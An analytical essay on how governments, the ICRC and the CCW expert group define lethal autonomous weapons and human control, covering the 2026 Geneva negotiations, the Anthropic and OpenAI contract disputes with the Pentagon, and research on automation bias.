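| Radar-hunting munition | Not covered: "evolution" | Not covered: "higher-level intent" | Covered: "select and engage" | Not covered: "other than ordnance" | Covered: "select and apply force" |
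| Automatic air defence | Not covered: "impossibility for termination" | Not covered: "higher-level intent" | Covered: "operator-supervised" systems are included | Not covered: "any involvement" | Covered: "select and apply force" |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Not covered: "absence of human intervention" | Not covered: "higher-level intent" | Not covered: an operator "selected" the target | Not covered: "any involvement" | Not covered: "without human intervention" |
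| Target-recommendation tool | Not covered: "lethal payload" | Unclear: "understanding" | Not covered: "engage" | Not covered: "any involvement" | Not covered: "apply force" |

The US and ICRC definitions each cover two of the five weapons, Harpy and Phalanx, and the Chinese and Russian definitions cover none. Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and Phalanx is older.

The drone's classification depends on whether the pilot's choice of target holds until impact. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. According to *Just Security*, the pilots selected the final targets, but the drones could also identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras and continue after losing the signal. If a drone's software switched to another aircraft after the link failed, the drone itself would have selected the target and would meet both the US and ICRC definitions. An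 inspector could not tell from a drone's exterior whether its software would switch targets.

In 2011, the British definition clearly would not have covered the recommendation tool. Modern AI systems can take an instruction in ordinary language and propose steps to carry it out, and whether that counts as "understanding" intent is debatable. A definition written for machines of the distant future may therefore fit office software better than it fits a missile.

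CSIS is concerned about recommendation tools for another reason. Software can already combine sensor data and assign targets, and CSIS expects it to do so soon without an operator, but readers of the US definition look for the drone or missile that delivers the force. CSIS therefore proposes to define an autonomous weapon as "any agent", whether inside a munition or commanding one, that can select and engage targets by itself. This would cover the tool in the table only if the army no longer had a person really deciding on each strike, and it would do so even if every missile the tool commanded were an ordinary guided one.

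### The case for a narrow definition

China defends a narrow scope partly for clarity. It argues that broader discussions produce more disagreement, and that separating automatic from autonomous weapons would make the talks "more scientific and accurate". The American definition also has unclear terms, and the political scientist Heather Roff has criticised "select" and "engage" as open to interpretation. But China's text is no easier to apply, because whether a machine has exceeded "human expectations" depends on whose expectations count and whether anyone recorded them. Its narrow definition is clear only in that it plainly excludes almost every existing weapon.

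Protecting defensive systems is a more substantial reason for a narrow definition. China warns that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. An air-defence battery may have to react faster than a person can, and it usually fires at missiles rather than people. But the American exemption for supervised local defence protects such batteries while still counting them as autonomous weapons. China itself suggested that the expert group distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. A ban that used these distinctions could exempt the battery and still cover a drone that hunts soldiers, but China's proposed ban uses neither.

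Chinese diplomats also dispute that their definition is narrow. Members of China's delegation told the political scientists Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode in interviews that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, the ban would soon cover real weapons. Even so, the prospect of more extreme weapons does not justify leaving out a weapon like the V2U, which already raises the question of who chose the target.

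The 2018 meeting gives little support to the idea that a narrow text may attract governments that would refuse a wider one. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on any new law, although China had just proposed its five features. They objected to any binding treaty, and covering fewer weapons did not change that.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later led the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09, gives a reason to doubt that banning a category of weapon is the right approach. He sees AI as an enabling technology, more like the combustion engine than the aircraft carrier, so it can be used in almost any weapon. He has defended the directive's approach as "sound", though as the official in charge he had a stake in it. His argument supports reviewing each weapon more than a narrow definition, because a review can cover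 a wide range of weapons without forbidding them. A treaty could also require reviews, but governments would have to agree on what the reviews must prevent. The American directive leaves that to the judgment of Pentagon officials.

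## The definition negotiated in Geneva, 2024 to 2026

Despite these differences, the CCW's expert group agreed on a description of LAWS on 4 September 2026. The description is paragraph 25 of the report on the group's 2024 to 2026 sessions, which members adopted by consensus. The group calls it a working "characterization", and Pakistan's delegate pointed out that it forbids nothing by itself. But treaty negotiators would probably start from its wording.

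The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, built the text from a draft that he revised repeatedly from 2024 onwards. The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) gives the version of 18 December 2025. From 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegations argued over the last disputed words. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains automatic transcriptions of these meetings, not official records. In several places the software transcribed "lethal force" as "little force", and many delegates spoke through interpreters, so their exact words may have differed slightly.

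The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the adopted wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under that wording, a LAWS combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention from a person operating it. A system must meet all of these conditions, and sub-paragraphs A to C then adjust the definition's scope.

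| Part of the definition | Draft of December 2025 | Chair's proposal of 31 August 2026 | Adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts connect | "functionally integrated" | "operate together" | "operating together" |
| Link to the functions | "can" | "to" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | "identify, select, and engage" | "identify, select and engage" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
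| Effect on people | None stated | "with lethal force" | "results in loss of life" |

### Identify, select and engage

Unlike the American and ICRC definitions, paragraph 25 also requires a weapon to identify its targets. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations were still discussing ICRC wording for these "critical functions" on the last day of the September 2025 session. The December draft required all three functions. Norway called this "a big concession", because identification had previously been an alternative condition, not an additional one. Italy supported the change and wanted the definition to cover only weapons that are autonomous in all three.

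The extra word, "identify", could exclude crude weapons. A gun turret that fires at anything moving inside a fence selects its targets without a soldier's help, but it does not identify them unless detecting movement counts as identifying. South Africa wanted to require that a system "positively identify" its target, to make accountability easier. Norway replied that a weapon too unreliable to do so is even more concerning and should be covered. The group did not add "positively", but Norway's argument also applies, less strongly, to "identify".

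### Operating together

A modern weapon may consist of a radar, a command computer and a launcher many kilometres apart. Russia and Mexico wanted the definition to cover such distributed systems, and the phrase "functionally integrated" was meant to do this. The June 2026 draft, quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026), applied the phrase to the technological components.

The United States objected to the phrase "functionally integrated", saying it "really doesn't work for us", and proposed wording under which the system as a whole, not its individual components, would identify and engage the target. Israel feared that the phrase would cover outside equipment that only supplies information, and proposed "their integral technological components" instead. On the afternoon of 31 August the chair replaced the phrase with "operate together". He said this meant the same thing in simpler language,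 and the UK preferred it because "functionally integrated" had no settled definition.

Writing for EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. On his reading, functional integration excluded the station because the weapon does not need it, whereas a station and a battery can easily be said to operate together. In a networked force, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The machines that make up the "weapon system" can then change from one strike to the next, and they cannot always be identified in advance.

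Sari adds that the word "capable" widens the scope further. Read literally, it could cover a sensor merely because the sensor might feed a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon. Governments might then have to include that sensor in the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the group intended it.

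Objections from the United States and Israel may therefore have led to a wider text than the one they opposed. Australia said the group did not aim to cover decision-support software that only provides information to a weapon. But the adopted wording could cover the software CSIS worries about, which would assign targets without an operator.

### Capability against design

The December draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target. India and Israel preferred "designed to". Israel argued that weapons treaties, including the CCW's own protocols, usually define weapons by their design. India stressed that its wording was less restrictive than Protocol III's "primarily designed to", which had caused disputes. Switzerland objected that either version would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

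The chair's proposal of 31 August dropped "can" and referred to components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage. India welcomed this as a bridge between the two positions. Ireland warned that "to" might refer only to the designers' intentions. The UK, the United States, Russia and Pakistan also asked to restore "can", while Israel and Greece preferred "to". The UK wanted "can" because a weapon that can kill still fits the definition when a soldier uses it to destroy an empty truck.

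According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, China's delegate proposed a much narrower test that would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". He gave the example of a device that lights up or marks a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. The chair responded with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be highly effective against tanks. Norway had already called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". It added that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill, so such a test would cover only anti-personnel systems.

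The adopted phrase, "is capable of", is at least as clear as "can". A few hours before the group adopted the report, the chair stated that these words "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The characterisation does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and he noted that the group had considered proposals to make it do so and had not adopted them. He then invited comments, and no delegation disputed his reading.

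This record would make it harder for a government to argue later that an armed drone is not covered by the text because its manufacturer sells it for reconnaissance. It does not rule out that argument, because the chair's statement explains paragraph 25 but is not part of its wording.

### Lethal force and loss of life

Russia, the United States, Israel, India and South Korea wanted the definition to refer to killing, since the group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons. Russia first proposed "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon met the definition until after it had fired. The chair proposed "with lethal force" and told Panama that he needed the words to get consensus.

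Panama asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb, but did not kill him, would fall outside the text. Belgium said the wording would exclude cyber weapons, less-than-lethal weapons and others with no inherent capacity to kill. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, it also said that accepting "lethal" at all had already been a major concession. Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise. Belgium, Norway and Canada could accept this, and the United States was open to it. Brazil suggested "physical force", which would have excluded purely digital attacks but covered weapons that only injure.

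The final wording, "in a way that results in loss of life", looks closer to Russia's first proposal than to any of these compromises. However, it follows the words "is capable of", so a weapon only has to be able to kill to meet this condition. Sub-paragraph B adds that a LAWS stays in scope when it is used to injure people or destroy objects. The chair told delegates to read the two provisions together. On that reading, an autonomous drone that attacks parked trucks is covered if its warhead could kill a driver.

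Sub-paragraph B does not help with weapons that cannot kill. An autonomous turret that blinds people with a laser would fall outside paragraph 25, even though Protocol IV might ban the laser itself. IHL would still apply to such a weapon, as France pointed out, but any new safeguards written for LAWS would not.

### When people choose the target

Sub-paragraph A has the greatest effect on what the definition covers. In December 2025 it contained one sentence, which kept a system within the definition even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". By the summer of 2026 it contained two sentences. One keeps a system within the definition when a person determines only "a set of potential targets". The other excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

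Brazil understood the exclusion as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that homes in on the tank a soldier chose. Israel and Turkey considered the exclusion essential. Norway thought the new draft was "a marked step back", because a system that operates for a long time or over a wide area raises concerns about human control even if an operator chose its target. Norway would have dealt with such systems through the rules rather than the definition.

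Pakistan saw a more serious danger in the words "group of targets". Armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counted as a group that personnel had determined, the exclusion would cancel the sentence before it, and the definition would cover very little. The ICRC therefore asked for "group of specific targets". The chair preferred "specific group of targets", because the ICRC's order would require personnel to pick out each target individually. China wanted to delete the sentence that keeps systems in scope, saying it might cover ordinary missiles, but the chair insisted on keeping the two sentences together.

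The delegations also disagreed about timing. Brazil noted that a loitering munition might search for its target for hours or days while the situation on the ground changed. It proposed that the exclusion apply only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The chair shortened this to "the moment of engagement".

Belgium and Nigeria worried that the extra words could exclude more autonomous weapons from the definition. Turkey explained that they would exclude fewer, because a weapon would have to meet a second condition to be excluded. Turkey opposed the addition for this reason, while Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text.

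The other objections were mostly practical:

- The UK said that nobody fixes the exact moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided bomb meets its target. It proposed "circumstances of engagement".
- The United States found both "moment" and "circumstances" hard to understand, and proposed "the timing of the attack".
- China pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and said that the condition would turn many non-autonomous weapons into LAWS.
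- Israel argued that the essential question is who chose the target, not when the weapon strikes it.
- Singapore observed that an operator cannot determine the weather or the enemy's reactions, and suggested that personnel "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack".

Brazil rejected Singapore's version because it would still exclude a weapon whose operators did not know the conditions in which it would strike. None of the proposals succeeded. The understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September depends only on who determined the targets. India, Singapore and Japan had argued that other parts of the report already dealt with duration and area.

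### A convoy and a class of vehicles

Suppose an operator watches twelve enemy tanks driving along a road and sends an autonomous munition to attack them, and the munition decides which tank to hit. Norway gave almost this example, "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", of a group whose members share an identity because they are in the same place at the same time. The chair also described "a particular formation that the personnel identified" as a specific group. Because the tanks count as a specific group, the munition is not a LAWS in this attack.

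If the operator instead tells the same munition to search a valley and attack any enemy tank it finds, the operator has chosen a category of targets, and the munition determines which objects belong to it and which to strike. Under the chair's recorded understanding, the munition is a LAWS, because setting a category of targets does not exclude a system from the definition. Norway thought that even three named enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not form a specific group.

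The same munition thus changes category depending on the order given. The chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", but the exclusion depends on what the personnel do in a particular attack. Lundgren and Wood's drone had the same problem. This is manageable in a rule on use, since a commander knows which order he gave. It is harder to manage in a rule on production or sale, because no attack has happened and no order has been given.

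The convoy also shows why the failed proposals on time mattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks can be up to 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes and up to 180 kilometres away after six hours, so the area the munition might have to search grows more than 300-fold. By then the tanks may have scattered or joined civilian traffic, and the munition must pick them out again without help. If the group's identity depends on place and time, as Norway suggested, the exclusion should lapse at some point, but paragraph 25 gives no indication of when.

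The definition still covers weapons that armies already have. Israel's Harpy qualifies because it could kill a radar's crew, and the Phalanx gun in automatic mode probably does too, since it could shoot down a crewed aircraft. Norway acknowledged that some delegations wanted to keep such close-in defences out, and Czechia asked the group not to cover them automatically. Russia's V2U drone also fits if the reports of its autonomy are accurate. The ban China proposed in 2022 would cover none of these three weapons, yet China joined the consensus.

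### What the broad wording cost

Governments could accept a broad definition more easily because the report created no new duties. Turkey agreed to it on the understanding that paragraph 25 was "descriptive" and that the text would not alter any state's legal obligations. It also stated for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Sub-paragraph C makes the definition provisional. In December it allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and by August delegates were describing a version that also allowed for inclusion. A later negotiation could therefore widen the scope as well as narrow it. Norway warned, however, that a ceiling is hard to raise once negotiators have set it, and that narrowing a broad definition later is easier than broadening a narrow one.

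The definition stayed fairly broad, but the rules attached to it became weaker. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Delegations also rewrote the clauses on control and human judgment that week.

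According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the report, but it still contains useful elements, including the characterisation. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. They mostly kept its scope, except for adding the condition on loss of life.

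### The November 2026 Review Conference

The report recommended that the parties to the CCW, at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate, saying that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

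By September, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55 percent. This majority was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

Instead, the conference extended the expert group's mandate by two years. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Because the parties left the legal form undecided, the wording of paragraph 25 could define a treaty's scope or remain a description in a political document.

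## What counts as human control

Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the Geneva text covers. A second disputed term, human control, determines what armed forces would have to do with those weapons. Hardly any government opposes human control. China promises that its "acceptable" autonomous weapons would always be under human control. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the CCW parties in September 2026 that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

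A soldier who picks out a tank and fires at it controls the attack. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it also controls the attack, but in a weaker sense. A rule that counts both as human control restricts very little.

### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. A few weeks earlier, the British government had assured Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 asked what kind of control ministers meant, and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack.

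Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff explained the adjective in a 2016 paper. They started from the widely shared view that no machine should apply force with no human control at all. They added that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" rules out that second case. Its advocates require roughly the following:

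- *A predictable system.* The weapon behaves reliably, and its users can foresee what will set it off.
- *An informed operator.* The person launching the attack knows how the weapon works, what result they want and what else is in the area.
- *Limits on the attack.* The operator restricts how long the weapon searches, over what area and for what kinds of target.
- *The ability to intervene.* Someone can stop or change the attack in time for it to matter.

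Moyes also wanted a person to be accountable for the result. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) explains how these elements depend on one another. For example, limiting the types of target helps an operator because fewer civilian vehicles will resemble the weapon's intended targets. The group also warned that an off switch is not enough on its own. An operator who doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit doesn't know when to use the switch.

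These conditions must all be met, and they define the control a weapon needs rather than the weapon itself, so each added condition makes the restriction stronger.

An operator who has just watched live video of an empty stretch of desert could meet all four conditions by sending a munition to hunt armoured vehicles there for 15 minutes. Sending the same munition to search a populated district overnight would probably meet the first condition at most.

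### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States never accepted the phrase "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09 instead requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unlike Article 36's wording, this requires only that the design allow judgment, applies to the use of force in general rather than to each individual attack, and lets the Pentagon decide what level is appropriate.

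The American delegation defended this wording in a 2018 paper for the expert group, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and that the appropriate level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who decides to release a munition over a valley has therefore exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the munition explodes.

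The American paper also reasonably objected to the rival phrase because an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the machine recommends. Article 36 wanted to exclude the same kind of operator. The two sides agree about the problem, but the American wording addresses it only if someone outside the Pentagon can say that a given level of judgment was too low.

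### The expert group's phrase

When delegations drafted guiding principles in 2019, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*. The group settled for stating that human judgement is essential. By late 2024 its working draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human control and judgement", later reordered as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

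In September 2025, Pakistan distinguished judgement from control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

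The adjective "context-appropriate" was harder to define. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether it meant that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target on its own. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists this among several open questions. If so, carefully programming a weapon and then launching it could be enough, and the phrase would mean nearly the same as the American one.

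### How the requirement shrank

The table follows the requirement through four versions of the text.

| Version | Wording on control | Consequence for a weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | LAWS without "appropriate control or human judgement are prohibited" | Banned |
| November 2024 | Ban on employing LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement | Use banned |
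| December 2025 | Such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law | No separate ban |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", tied to compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict | No separate ban |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the ban in the draft of 8 November 2024, but it was gone by the December 2025 draft. In that later draft, GGE on LAWS lists measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control, including a responsible chain of command, limits on an operation's duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

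Human Rights Watch objected that these duties did not make clear that weapons inherently lacking human control should be illegal. A state could acquire such a weapon and fail to take the recommended measures without breaking any rule specific to lethal autonomous weapons systems. It would break the law only if the weapon also violated international humanitarian law.

The December 2025 draft also omits an earlier safeguard against token control. In the July 2024 draft, the description of LAWS included weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", wording that Article 36 welcomed as a protection against bad-faith interpretation. A weapon that requires a person to press a button before each shot may now fall outside the definition, because that press is arguably a human intervention, in which case no clause on control would apply to it.

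Pressure on the text grew as the last session approached. The Reuters journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported that the United States had hardened its position over six months and had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries about the draft. The section on human judgment and control was among those still in dispute.

### The final report

Part of the last week's argument was about the word order in "human judgement and control", which Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep, according to Hankyoreh 21. They feared that in "control and human judgment" the word "human" no longer applied to control, so a machine might exercise control alone. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also called for "human" to be linked to both nouns.

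Delegations adopted the second order. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because, its delegate said in a United Nations transcript, the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If that is right, the change matters less than it seems to, though a government that wants a looser reading could still quote the new order.

The deletions were more serious. Hankyoreh 21 compared the June 2026 draft with the report published on 14 September and found that these provisions had gone:

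- a ban on using LAWS whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires;
- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how LAWS operate;
- a limit on the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out by itself;
- a rule that a weapon's targets and mission may not change substantially without a person's action or approval;
- a review of changes to existing LAWS that affect how they choose and attack targets.

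The removal of the fourth item is less certain than that of the others. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still recording its understanding of a paragraph 36(d) on "mission parameters". Delegations finished the text that evening, so they may have removed the rule in the last hours, or rewritten it so heavily that the magazine counted it as removed.

Most of these provisions spelled out one of the elements Article 36 had asked for. Israel objected to the first provision, saying that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm with the information available, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States called the provision redundant because another paragraph already required states to use LAWS only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the wording had long been in the draft without objection and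 fully reflected existing obligations.

Turkey argued that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it had never asked for that, only for weapons whose behaviour people can predict.

Earlier, in 2024, the United States had opposed a paragraph partly because existing IHL did not require the concepts in it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*. So delegations could ask to remove one provision because it repeated the law and another because it went beyond the law. Applied together, these objections would exclude almost any rule written specifically for autonomous weapons.

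### Targets: objects and people

Restricting what a weapon may attack is one of the simplest ways to control it. The December 2025 draft included a measure to restrict LAWS to "military objects". The ICRC understands this as a limit to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects that have become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily. A weapon that searches for hours could strike the bus after it has returned to civilian service, whereas a tank would remain a military objective throughout the search.

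The measure had already disappeared from the July 2026 draft. The ICRC asked for it back and did not succeed.

The ICRC also wanted a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but no draft from July 2024 through the final report included one. Its proposed text would have covered LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the Mine Ban Convention, as well as any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look much like one who is fighting. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Human Rights Watch supported the ban too, but told delegations that adding it could wait for treaty negotiations.

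After the Review Conference put off such negotiations, the ICRC renewed the demand. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on 3 December 2026, calls on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

### Restrictions that repeat existing law

Before the report's adoption, Turkey asked the chair to record how it understood the text. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. He added that sentences containing "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only to the extent that it already has them. France is a party to Additional Protocol I and Turkey is not, so on this reading the same sentence could require more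 of France.

Suppose a new clause forbids attacks without human control "where existing law requires human control". Any attack that breaks this clause already breaks existing law, so the clause forbids nothing new, though it can look like a restriction on autonomous weapons. The ICRC had warned about this in August, when it proposed its extra provisions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. A commentary for the Lieber Institute concluded that the final report does little more than restate it.

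Turkey's reading is one state's view, and it conflicts with how the drafts developed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair had moved human judgement and control from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. That move would make little sense if the phrase only repeated IHL. But the adopted text ties control to legal compliance, and nothing in the record shows that the other delegations rejected Turkey's interpretation.

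A clause that repeats existing law still requires whatever that law requires, and Sari argues that IHL already requires a good deal. An attacker must verify the target, which Sari divides into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the particular person or object. Because the duty concerns the actual target, a commander cannot fully discharge it when activating the weapon, before anyone knows what the weapon will find. If governments accepted this, a clause tied to IHL would require more than a careful launch. However, Sari allows machines to do parts of this work, and the governments that most often say existing law is sufficient have not agreed on what it requires of the human.

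### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The same kind of clause was central to a dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites reports that the military used Claude through Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform, in the January 2026 operation in Venezuela and in the Iran war.

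Anthropic insisted that the military not use its AI for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, which would have removed both restrictions.

In a company statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day be necessary for defence. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The company said that legal phrases in the compromise wording it received would let the department set the safeguards aside at will.

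The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate operational decisions. This is a serious argument, because elected governments, not suppliers, normally decide how armed forces fight, and a commander cannot easily plan operations that a vendor could veto.

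If both accounts are accurate, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a limit should exist apart from the law, and barely about what the military would do with Claude in the near future. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons once senior officials have approved them, so "all lawful purposes" includes them. The spokesman's assurance described what the department wanted at the time, and the department could change its mind without breaking any contract.

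On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

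OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and then published excerpts. The company described its limits as similar to Anthropic's, but its rule that the system must not "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

No US law or regulation contains a general requirement for human control of autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires only appropriate levels of human *judgment*. Read literally, the condition that human control be required may therefore never be met for a conventional weapon that has passed the Pentagon's review. The condition applies most clearly to nuclear weapons, because in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the US promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

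OpenAI defended the agreement on other grounds as well. It said that:

- the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later relaxation would not loosen the limits;
- the military can reach its models only through the cloud, and not on devices such as drones;
- OpenAI runs its own safety filters and has staff with security clearances involved.

The first of these matters because the White House ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026. The excerpts support it only in part. They cite the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the phrase "Department policy" in the sentence about human control has no date. Cloud-only access makes it hard to put a model inside a drone that may lose its radio link, but it does not prevent a model in a data centre from assigning targets to ordinary guided missiles, the kind of agent CSIS wants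 the definition to cover.

Drafters can go further than existing law when they want to, as they did in the contract's surveillance clauses. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with a list of existing legal authorities. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March that bans intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data. Agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so the new wording forbids something that the law allows. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out surveillance that is a by-product of another purpose. The new wording also begins by invoking consistency with applicable laws, which a government lawyer could read as a limit on the ban.

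A contract clause that repeats the law can still have some value, because a breach would give OpenAI its own grounds to object or end the agreement. Without the clause, only courts, inspectors and Congress could act. But OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach, which could be hard because its military customer classifies much of what it does.

### The person who presses the button

All these clauses assume that a person who takes part in an attack influences its outcome. The evidence on this is discouraging but uneven.

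*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examines automated functions in 28 air-defence systems and several accidents. They found that automation had turned crews from active controllers into supervisors. The crew's remaining role is small but extremely demanding, because they must notice within seconds or minutes when a usually reliable machine is wrong. They argue that a crew has meaningful control only if it understands both the situation and how the system reaches its decisions, and has time to question the machine.

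On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A human decided to fire, so the battery would count as under human control by most of the wordings proposed in Geneva.

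Bode and Watts also argue that governments have operated air-defence systems in this way for decades with little protest, and that this practice has set a standard for how little human involvement counts as "appropriate". Bode and Watts's accident cases cannot show how often crews catch a machine's mistake, since a correct override rarely leads to an inquiry.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a controlled experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention, and the others had only the instruments. The researchers told participants that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time,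 compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

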